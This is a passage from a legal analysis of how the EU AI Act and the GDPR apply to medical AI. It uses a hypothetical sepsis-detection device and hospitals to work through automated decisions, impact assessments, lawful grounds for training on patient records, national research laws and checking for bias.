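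| | Sepsis device: Article 6(1) only | Ambulance dispatch tool: Annex III only | Emergency triage device: possibly both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 to 15 and 17, and the general duties in Article 26 | yes | yes | yes |
| Start date | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | not settled |
| Telling people about the system, Article 26(11) | no | yes | probably |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | no | yes, for public bodies and private providers of public services | probably, for the same deployers |
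| Explanation of a decision, Article 86 | no | yes, if the other conditions are met | probably, on the same conditions |

The entries for the triage device are uncertain because the articles use different wording. Article 27 refers to systems covered by Article 6(2), so a hospital could argue that it no longer applied if the Commission's final guidelines gave priority to the product route. That argument would be weaker for Article 86, which refers to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, because emergency triage is on that list whichever route takes priority.

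Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must rest on the system's output, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the right can apply even when a dispatcher approved the decision not to send an ambulance. Article 86 was not postponed, but it can have little effect until the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply.

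As a result, someone who waited too long for an ambulance may have a right to an explanation under the AI Act, while a patient whose sepsis the software missed has no such right. One argument for the difference is that a notified body examines the sepsis device before sale, and the patient has a doctor who may owe an explanation under national law on patients' rights. However, the notified body assesses the product, not how hospital D uses it. National law may also entitle the patient to an explanation of the diagnosis and treatment, but not of how a score influenced either.

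### Is there official guidance on the two laws together?

By early December 2026, the European Commission and the EDPB had neither adopted joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR nor published a draft. The EDPB's October 2025 announcement, *109th Plenary meeting*, confirmed that the board was working on them with the Commission's AI Office. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft was due in the following months. In June, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* suggested that a final version could arrive by the end of the year. That now looks unlikely, because a public consultation would have to come first.

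Companies and hospitals therefore have to compare the two laws for themselves. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as product-safety law with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right. This helps explain why the AI Act mostly regulates the system and the GDPR mostly regulates what an organisation does with someone's data.

### Representative data and data minimisation

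Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires the provider to assess how much data it needs and whether the available data are suitable. The GDPR requires the controller to be able to show that the personal data it uses are necessary. A written calculation of the number of sepsis cases needed for each group of patients would help the company meet both requirements.

It would also show where extra data are useful. To get 246 cases from the smaller ethnic group into its test data, the company could enlarge the whole data set about tenfold, by adding more than 1.8 million records. Or it could seek more patients only from that group and use all their records for testing. At a sepsis rate of 2%, about 11,000 additional admissions would be enough. The smaller collection is better for data minimisation and would still let the company test accuracy for that group.

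The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest similar methods. They are still a consultation version and concern data that private organisations collect from the internet, but the advice applies fairly well to patient records. They advise developers to set precise criteria before collecting data, consider synthetic data, filter out categories they do not need, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible. For accuracy, the EDPB recommends using reliable sources, recording when the data were obtained and validating them before training. This fits Article 10's requirement that data be as free of errors as possible, so the accuracy requirements of the AI Act and the GDPR are largely consistent.

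The AI Act and the GDPR can still conflict over particular variables. The company has to know patients' ethnicity to find the additional 11,000 admissions, even if the model never uses it. Under a strict reading of data minimisation, the company would leave ethnicity out, and Article 4a's exception for bias checks is narrow.

### Human oversight and automated decisions

The AI Act's human oversight requirements overlap with Article 22 of the GDPR, but satisfying one does not guarantee compliance with the other. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of a system, and Article 26 concerns the staff who oversee it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow for health data. The hospital would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's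 explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient who is confused from sepsis may be unable to consent.

Hospitals will usually say that Article 22 does not apply because a doctor makes the decision, but the Court of Justice made this argument harder to rely on in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

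The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have said that it had not made a decision.

A sepsis score is also a probability calculated from personal data, and a decision to give or withhold treatment can significantly affect the patient. But the ruling applies less clearly to a hospital. It concerned contracts, and a doctor who can examine the patient usually has much more independent information than a bank clerk with a credit score. The gap in protection is also smaller, because Hospital D is the controller for both the score and the treatment, with the company as its processor, so the patient knows whom to ask.

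The word "decision" may nevertheless have a broad meaning outside banking. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which deal with online platforms, do not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system could be a decision under Article 22, especially where the consequences are serious. If recommending content can qualify, a clinical score should not be excluded merely because someone else makes a decision after it.

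How staff use the score is therefore likely to matter most. Three arrangements at hospital D show the range:

- A nurse receives an alert, examines the patient and calls a doctor, who orders tests and decides on treatment. Article 22 almost certainly does not apply, because the alert only starts an ordinary clinical assessment.
- An alert automatically prepares a prescription for antibiotics, and doctors sign nearly all of them from another ward without looking at the patient. This is close to SCHUFA, and the signature may not be enough to keep the decision outside Article 22.
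- A specialist team visits only the 20 patients with the highest scores each day. Nobody considers whether the patient in 21st place should have a visit. For that patient, the decision not to send the team may be fully automated, even though ward staff continue their normal care.

The third arrangement is easy to overlook because oversight often focuses on alerts rather than on patients who trigger none. A hospital could reduce the problem by letting ward staff request a visit for any patient and by reviewing a sample of patients with low scores.

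Hospitals might record how often doctors reject alerts to show that the doctors exercise real judgement. A high rejection rate is fairly good evidence of this, but a low one is ambiguous, since doctors may agree with an accurate system after careful thought. Notes showing that someone examined the patient or considered other causes of a fever would be more convincing. The same notes would help the hospital check its oversight under the AI Act, so they can serve as evidence under both the Act and the GDPR, even though the legal tests differ.

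### Two kinds of impact assessment

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale processing of health data is a listed example. Hospital D will therefore almost certainly need an assessment before it runs the sepsis software on its patients, and the company will need another for training the software. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data-protection authority before starting the processing.

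The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act applies to fewer organisations. It covers public bodies and private organisations providing public services when they use an Annex III system, as well as any deployer that uses AI to price life or health insurance. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

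An ambulance service that wants to use an AI dispatch tool would probably need both assessments. The data protection assessment would cover, for example, whether the tool needs recordings of every call and how long the service should keep them. The fundamental rights assessment would cover whether callers with strong accents might wait longer. The two overlap because the GDPR assessment also covers risks to people's rights more generally, but it starts from data processing and does not always extend to the whole service.

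The amended Article 27(4), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows the deployer to refer to the data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it. The AI Office's template must also allow this. According to Roccia, the joint guidelines could go further and accept a single document for both assessments. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, said at a conference in Dublin that an organisation that needs a fundamental rights assessment will most likely need a data protection one as well, but "the reverse isn't necessarily true". For the sepsis software, for example, Hospital D needs only the GDPR assessment, although it could sensibly use that document to consider discrimination and access to care too.

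Article 26(9) of the AI Act also links the two laws by requiring deployers to use the company's instructions when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. Good figures in those instructions on accuracy for different patients would make hospital D's assessment much more useful, and the hospital could not easily produce them itself before buying the software.

### Instructions, notices and explanations

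The AI Act's instructions are for deployers, while Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require controllers to inform the people whose data they use. One document therefore cannot serve both purposes, although some of the same facts can be used for both. Hospital D needs to know that accuracy falls when blood tests are missing. A patient is more likely to need to know that the hospital uses software to look for signs of sepsis, what data it uses and who else receives that data.

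The GDPR requires more detail where Article 22 applies. The controller must then give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person. The Court of Justice explained this duty in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

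A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. A detailed account of every step would not be enough either. The Court suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. If the company believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which would weigh the interests on both sides. National law could not simply exclude such information from the right of access.

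For the sepsis software, such an explanation might be that a pulse of 95 instead of 118, with everything else unchanged, would not have triggered an alert. This is much more useful to a patient than a list of the model's 60 variables. It could still mislead, because pulse, temperature and breathing rate tend to rise together, and a patient whose pulse alone differed might be medically unusual. The company would need to design the software so that hospital D could obtain these explanations. Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so it does not clearly oblige the company to build such features.

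A patient can rely on Dun & Bradstreet Austria only if an automated decision has been made. If a doctor examined the patient and used the sepsis score as one piece of information, the GDPR does not clearly give the patient a right to an explanation of the score's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill this gap for an Annex III system, because it does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it does not cover the sepsis device. The patient can still request a copy of their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The copy should include any score or alert stored in their record, though a score of 0.34 may mean little to them without an explanation.

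The two laws do not conflict here. Roccia reports Pažereckaitė's view that transparency under the AI Act can help organisations meet the GDPR's general duty of accountability. At the same event, Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the software company Blackboard, pointed out that the GDPR requires transparency so that people can exercise their rights, while under the AI Act it can help build trust in the technology.

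### Incident reports and breach notices

A company can investigate an incident once for all the laws that apply, but it may have to send separate reports to different authorities by different deadlines. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration, destruction or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. The controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected.

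A serious incident under the AI Act is an event in which an AI system leads to death, serious harm to health or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, among other outcomes. Providers normally have up to 15 days to report, or 10 days after a death. For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report deaths and injuries to the device authorities under the MDR, which has similar deadlines.

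| Event at hospital D | Report under the MDR | Report under the AI Act | Notice under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update stops the alerts and a patient dies | yes | no, unless it also breaches fundamental rights | no, unless there was also a security failure |
| A thief takes an unencrypted laptop with patient records | no | no | yes |
| The software repeatedly misses sepsis in one ethnic group, and patients suffer serious harm | yes | probably, if this amounts to unlawful discrimination | no |
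| An attacker changes blood results, the software misses a case and the patient dies | probably | possibly | yes |

In the last case, hospital D has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, even if nobody yet knows whether the altered results caused the death. The company has longer to submit its device report, but it depends on the hospital for information. Both deadlines would be easier to meet if the purchase contract required each to tell the other within a day.

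On 3 December 2026, Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the differences between the EU's notification rules are an additional burden for companies. The proposed GDPR amendment is meant to address this, but it is still in the legislative process, and the 72-hour deadline remains in force.

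## On what legal ground may patient records train and test a model?

Anyone who trains or tests a model on identifiable patient records needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and an exception under Article 9(2) to the ban on processing health data. The Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023 that both are required (case C-667/21). The exception is usually harder to find, because most of the suitable ones apply only if EU or national law provides for them. The sepsis company could therefore have a ground for using hospital C's records but not hospital A's.

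### The lawful basis

Three of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR are realistic for model building: consent, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests. A public university or hospital will normally rely on its public task, which must have a basis in law, such as a statute that makes research part of the university's job. A company will normally rely on legitimate interests. It must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the patients' interests and rights. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

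In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interests can support the development of an AI model, depending on the circumstances. The sepsis company has a lawful interest in a product that works, and earlier treatment would benefit patients too. But patients gave the information in confidence and may not expect a software company to have it. The company's case would be stronger if it removed free-text notes, pseudonymised the records and let patients opt out.

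### The exceptions for health data

Five of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) are relevant to model building.

Explicit consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and patients can withdraw it at any time. Consent works well for a study that recruits new patients, but the company would have to contact people from 200,000 past admissions. If half of them agreed, the 120 sepsis cases from the smaller ethnic group would fall to about 60, and people who recovered well might be more likely to reply. The GDPR does not require consent for the records of patients who have died, though national rules on medical confidentiality often still apply to them. Training done before a patient withdrew consent remains lawful, but if the company then removes that patient's record from the test data, it can no longer reproduce its original accuracy figure exactly.

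The substantial public interest ground in Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR requires an EU or national law that is proportionate and protects patients' rights. A company cannot rely on this ground just because its product would save lives.

The health-care exception in Article 9(2)(h) covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, under a duty of professional secrecy. Hospital D could reasonably argue that this exception covers checking the purchased software on its own patients' records. The argument is much weaker for product development, and for a university that has no part in the patients' care.

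Article 9(2)(i) covers public interests in health, including high standards of quality and safety for medical devices, and again requires a basis in law. The MDR obliges manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. If the sepsis software began to miss cases at hospital D, the company could cite that duty when requesting the relevant records, but the duty would not justify using them to train an entirely new model.

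The scientific research exception in Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR is often the best fit. Its wording doesn't restrict it to universities, and under recital 159 research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development and privately funded research. But the research must have a basis in EU or national law that provides specific safeguards. A company must therefore show that its work is research and find a law that lets private companies use health data for it.

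| Exception | Sepsis company | University | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | impractical for most old records | suitable for studies that recruit patients | possible, but patients must feel free to refuse |
| Substantial public interest | only if a law covers companies | only if a law covers the project | only if a law covers the project |
| Health care | no, unless it acts as a hospital's processor | no, unless it also treats the patients | good for checks on its own wards, weak for a product to sell |
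| Public health | best for the safety of a device already on sale | possible where a law provides for the study | possible for quality and safety checks under a law |
| Scientific research | uncertain, and depends on national law | usually the best fit | good where national law allows it |

### Reuse for research

Hospitals collected the records for care. Article 5 of the GDPR treats research as compatible with that purpose if it has the safeguards Article 89 requires. For other purposes, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship with the patients, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. The company could argue that training a sepsis model is closely linked to treating sepsis and has little effect on individual patients. The sensitivity of the records and the commercial purpose weigh against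 compatibility.

Recital 50 suggests that a controller needs no separate legal basis for a compatible purpose. Hospital A, which collected the records, can rely on this more safely than the company, which becomes a new controller when it receives them. Even for a compatible purpose, processing patient records still requires an exception under Article 9.

Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use anonymous data if that is enough for their purpose, and otherwise pseudonymised data where possible. EU or national law may restrict some of the patients' rights, including the rights of access and objection, if exercising them would seriously impair the research. If the same processing also serves another purpose, those restrictions apply only to the research. A company that used one data set for a scientific paper and for a product could not assume that the restrictions covered both uses.

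The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), adopted for consultation in April, address the boundary between research and product development. According to Ravia and Hammer's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (2026), they give six indicative factors for deciding whether processing counts as scientific research, and they apply to companies as well as universities. It is therefore hard to argue that commercial funding alone disqualifies a project. However, Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that they do not deal specifically with health data or national research law. They can help the sepsis company decide whether it is doing research, but not whether hospital A may give it the records.

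### Representative data without permission to collect them

Recital 63 of the AI Act confirms that the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically states otherwise, as it does in Article 4a on bias checks and Article 59 on regulatory sandboxes. The company might argue that Article 10 also gives it a legal ground, because the article requires representative data and hospital records are the only good source. This argument is weak because Article 10 does not oblige anyone to build a high-risk system or require hospitals to supply records.

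If the company cannot lawfully obtain enough records, it has to narrow the software's intended purpose, find other data or not sell the product.

### Reuse inside a regulatory sandbox

Article 59 lets participants in a regulatory sandbox develop, train and test certain AI systems on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in one of several areas, including the detection, diagnosis and treatment of disease. Recital 140 links Article 59 to Articles 6(4) and 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, so Article 59 can help establish both that the new purpose is compatible with the original one and that an exception permits the use of health data.

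The sepsis company would also have to meet these conditions:

- It needs the data to satisfy the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough.
- It monitors the project for high risks to patients' rights and can stop the processing if necessary.
- It keeps the data in an isolated environment under its control, and only authorised people have access.
- It shares the original data only as data-protection law allows, and shares no personal data created in the sandbox outside it.
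- The processing does not lead to decisions about the patients or affect their data-protection rights.
- It deletes the data when its participation ends or the retention period expires.
- It keeps logs during the project and includes a detailed account of the training and testing in its technical documentation.
- The authority publishes a short summary of the project.

Article 59 suits a company that already has access to patient records but lacks a legal ground for training a model on them. It does not require hospitals to hand over records, and it leaves in place national laws that prohibit reuse for other purposes. An auditor could read how the company trained the model, but the deletion rule would leave the company without the records needed to train it again.

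### How national rules differ

Member states add their own conditions for health data under Article 9(4) of the GDPR and write many of the laws on which the exceptions for research and public interest depend. Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026) describes the result as years of fragmented national approaches. Germany, Italy and France, for example, take very different approaches.

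Section 6 of Germany's Health Data Use Act (Gesundheitsdatennutzungsgesetz), in force since March 2024, allows health-care institutions to reuse their own treatment records without consent for quality assurance, medical research and statistics. They must pseudonymise the records and anonymise them as soon as the purpose allows, and they generally may not pass them to third parties. Publicly funded groups of institutions can use records jointly if, among other conditions, the data-protection authority agrees. Other researchers may be able to rely on section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act, but their interests must considerably outweigh the patients'. State hospital laws and the criminal law on medical secrecy can add obstacles.

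Article 8 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, declares research to create AI systems for health care to be of substantial public interest, which is a ground for processing health data under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. The article covers public and non-profit bodies, certain research hospitals, and private health companies that take part in projects with them. These organisations can reuse records stripped of direct identifiers without new consent, and a general notice on a website can be enough to inform patients. They must notify the data-protection authority, the Garante, and can start after 30 days unless the Garante blocks the project.

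In France, health research must serve the public interest. The organisation responsible either declares that it follows a reference methodology issued by the data-protection authority (CNIL) or applies for authorisation. For research on existing records, the usual methodology does not require consent, but researchers must in principle inform patients individually and let them object.

| | Germany | Italy | France |
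|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reuse records without consent? | the institution that treated the patients, under section 6 | public and non-profit bodies, research hospitals and their company partners | public or private bodies with a project in the public interest |
| Can a company receive them? | generally not under section 6 | yes, within a qualifying joint project | yes, under a CNIL methodology or authorisation |
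| What do patients receive? | general public information, and details on request | notice, which can be general | in principle individual notice and a chance to object |
| Role of the authority | must agree to certain joint uses | 30 days in which to block a project | sets the methodology or authorises the project |

Suppose hospitals A and B are in Germany and hospital C is a public hospital in Italy. A and B can each study sepsis in their own records. They may be able to combine those records in a publicly funded project, but section 6 does not let them send the combined file to the company. Hospital C can give pseudonymised records to the company if they run a qualifying research project together and the Garante does not block it.

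If C contributed 60,000 of the 200,000 admissions, the company would be left with about 1,200 sepsis cases instead of 4,000. Assuming the same proportions at each hospital, only about 36 of those cases would come from the smaller ethnic group, and setting aside a fifth of the data for testing would put about seven of them in the test set. The company's data would then be lawful but probably could not satisfy Article 10 for a product sold across the EU.

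The company still has some options in Germany. Many German university hospitals ask patients for broad consent to medical research, so A and B might be able to share the records of patients who agreed to uses by companies. The company could also send its code to the hospitals and let them train the model there. The hospitals would still need to show that this was their own medical research and not just product development for the company, and it would matter whether the finished model contained personal data.

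If hospital C had been in France, the company might have received its records too, but it would probably have had to arrange for thousands of former patients to be notified individually. The GDPR has no general rule on which country's extra conditions apply when a controller in one member state uses health records from another, so a careful company would check the law in both countries.

### The proposal to amend the GDPR

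The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025), COM(2025) 837, published on 19 November 2025, would change the GDPR's rules on research and AI. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament has not adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. They will therefore miss the end-of-2026 deadline that the EU's heads of government had called for on all the pending simplification packages.

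The GDPR's articles do not currently define scientific research. Under the Commission's proposed definition, reproduced in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), research would have to contribute to existing scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follow ethical standards. It could include technological development and serve a commercial interest. Much of this is already in recital 159, but an article would carry more legal weight.

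The Council initially doubted the definition and removed it in its first compromise, a change that EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In April the Council's presidency restored the definition in a stricter form, which drew on the EDPB's new guidelines, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The draft of 22 June, in the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), required research to be autonomous and independent, to follow a systematic method, and to produce verifiable and transparent results. Companies could still carry out research and use the results commercially.

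The same draft contained three other changes for researchers. Reuse for research would count as compatible with the original purpose without the test in Article 6(4), which would clarify the current rule. Researchers could rely on legitimate interests if they met all the usual conditions. And a controller that reused data it had collected directly from people would not have to inform each of them if this was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as it protected their rights and informed the public. The GDPR's existing research exemption from giving notice covers only data obtained from someone else, so without the last change hospital A might have to write to every former patient.

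The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported much of this in a joint opinion in February 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they welcomed a common definition and the removal of the compatibility test. But they wanted a more precise definition. Stevens & Bolton reports that they asked for a systematic method, independence, and transparent, verifiable results, all of which appear in the Council's June draft.

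Parliament is divided. Its two lead negotiators on the file, Aura Salla and Marina Kaljurand, largely kept the Commission's definition in their joint draft report in June but later proposed opposing versions, according to Wyber. Salla's follows the OECD's approach to research and development, while Kaljurand's covers only autonomous research in the public interest and omits the sentence on commercial interests. Some amendments would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, and others would exclude them. If training and testing were excluded, even a university that built a sepsis model could be unable to rely on the GDPR's research rules for part of its work.

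Some members would delete the definition because it could weaken data protection. Wyber, who represents an organisation that campaigns for researchers and libraries, objects that regulators and courts would then have to draw the boundary case by case. The objection is fair, but a broad definition would also leave much of the uncertainty, since "contributing to society's wellbeing" could describe most medical products.

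The Commission also proposed an article confirming that controllers can use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The Council's presidency removed it in April, arguing that data-protection authorities already accepted this basis and that the GDPR should not favour a particular technology. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reported its return in September. It is now Article 88bis of the Council's position.

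The privacy group noyb strongly opposes the article. Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies could presume that their interests outweigh people's rights whenever they use data for AI, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) argues instead that the balancing test would still apply, because it is part of the legitimate-interests basis. noyb has the better argument on the safeguards. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, while the Council's refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, which generally depends on the person's situation.

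The dispute matters less for hospital records than it seems, because Article 88bis concerns only the lawful basis. The proposal has a separate exception for special categories of data in AI, but the Council has limited it to data that are present incidentally and residually. A developer that collected public web pages and accidentally included a post about someone's diabetes could use this exception, but would have to remove the post if it found it. The sepsis company could not use it, because its model needs patients' blood results. Under the June draft, a developer whose model needs such data must rely on one of the existing exceptions or another EU law, such as the AI Act's provision on bias.

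The proposal would therefore make it easier to show that a project is research, but it would not give companies a general right to train models on patient records or replace the national laws that cause most of the sepsis company's difficulties. The BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents biomedical societies, has asked for guidance, developed with experts from all member states, on applying the GDPR to health research. Such guidance could make national practice more consistent, but it cannot override a statutory ban such as Germany's.

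### Would rerunning a study count as research?

Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, welcomes the progress in the Council's text but wants further amendments. Its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, asks for a definition that recognises reproducibility research alongside basic and exploratory research.

A university team that reruns the sepsis study with the same records and code would add to knowledge whether or not it reproduced the published 80% figure. Under the Commission's definition, the team could argue that confirming or correcting a result contributes to existing scientific knowledge. The Council's June draft is slightly more helpful because it includes research that complements existing knowledge. A definition based on the OECD's criteria could be harder to meet, because those criteria include novelty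 and a team repeating someone else's analysis might struggle to call its work new.

If the rerun counts as research, the team can rely on the presumption of compatibility, the rules allowing longer storage and any national law based on Article 9(2)(j). If it does not, the team has to pass the ordinary compatibility test and find another exception for using the health data. Consent would usually be impractical. Checking the safety of a medical device might fit the public-health exception, but only if a law provided for it.

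Most academic reruns with a written protocol and published results would probably qualify even without Science Europe's amendment. The amendment would mainly reassure hospital lawyers and ethics committees that a study does not need a new hypothesis. It is less clear whether a rerun would qualify if it were done by hospital D's analyst, who repeats the study privately before the hospital buys the software, or by a competitor looking for mistakes. They might use the same methods as the university, but they may not be independent or intend to contribute to general knowledge.

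Informatics Europe, which represents university computer science departments and research laboratories, has gone further, calling for a "reproducibility mandate" tied to the research exemptions. This duty would fall on the original researchers, whereas Science Europe's request concerns the status of those who check their work.

Neither request alone would give those people access to patient records. In Italy, they would also have to show that Article 8 of Law 132/2025, which concerns research to create AI systems, covers a team that only checks an existing one. In Germany, section 6 would still generally prevent hospital A from sending its records to an outside university, even if everyone agreed that the rerun was scientific research.

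## May sensitive data be used to check a system for bias?

Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers and deployers use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in an AI system. The use must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions. The article has been in force since 27 July 2026, so the sepsis company can already rely on it, although its Article 10 duty to look for bias starts only in August 2028. Article 4a helps outsiders much less, because the company may not share the data with "other parties" and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

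Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not prevent bias, because other variables can act as proxies for it, as van Bekkum (2025) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. In the sepsis software, a postcode or a missing blood test might be such a proxy. Checking whether the software misses more cases in one ethnic group requires knowing which patients belong to that group. Age and sex are not special categories of data, but checking for bias by age still requires patients' diagnoses, which are health data.

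### Evidence of unequal performance

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) tested three systems that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, using 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. One system caught 69% of the cancers on light skin but 23% of those on dark skin, and another caught 41% and 12%. There were only 49 cancers on light skin and 48 on dark skin, but gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Further training on these photographs closed the gap, so the same kind of data helped both to detect the bias and to correct it.

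*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with radiologists on chest X-rays, using five data sets from around the world. The models consistently underdiagnosed marginalised groups relative to the radiologists, and the problem was worse for people in more than one such group, such as Black women. A company that checked sex and ethnicity separately could miss this additional bias.

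Some bias tests can be run without data on any real patient's ethnicity. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how the patient was described. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income.

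This method works when a model reads a description of the patient. The sepsis software has no field for ethnicity, so the company cannot swap the label to see whether the score changes and has to compare real patients instead.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The exception, which became Article 10(5) of the AI Act, dates from the Commission's first draft. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the GDPR had no specific EU-level exception for detecting bias, and the draft added one only for providers of high-risk systems.

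In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which would extend the exception to all AI systems and lower the standard for high-risk systems from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported a wider exception in principle, but in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) they asked the legislators to restore strict necessity in all cases. The Council and Parliament did so (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

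The Court of Justice has clarified what "strictly" requires, and Van Bekkum relies on two of its rulings. In Schecke (2010), the Court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive ones could still have achieved its aim. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), it required that rules on retaining communications data be precisely limited. The sepsis company would have to name the bias it is looking for rather than cite a general wish to make the software fair, explain why it needs ethnicity to find that bias, and use no more records than the test requires.

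### The six conditions

The conditions in Article 4a(1), in the text from the Future of Life Institute, are cumulative. For the sepsis company, they mean the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively. Published statistics on ethnicity by postcode would rarely be enough, because hospital patients differ from their neighbours.
- The company puts technical limits on reuse and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. It could keep ethnicity in a separate file that the training program cannot read.
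- Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a(2) extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The same six conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Hospital D can therefore use its own patients' sensitive data to check the sepsis software for bias. A hospital that builds its own sepsis model can also use the exception, even if the model is not high-risk. Article 4a(2) expressly does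 not require either hospital to do so.

This answers one of van Bekkum's main criticisms of Article 10(5). Bias often depends on where people use a system, but the old exception covered only the provider. A company could use the exception to look for bias in its data, but a hospital in another country, which knew the patients, could not.

The provider's permission is still narrower than the hospital's. Article 4a(1) refers to the duty to examine training, validation and testing data for bias, and van Bekkum read the same reference in Article 10(5) as not covering bias in the model itself. That seems too strict for testing data, which is used to show how the model performs. But the provider would struggle to use Article 4a(1) to monitor patients' ethnicity continuously after selling the system.

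### Is Article 4a a legal ground of its own?

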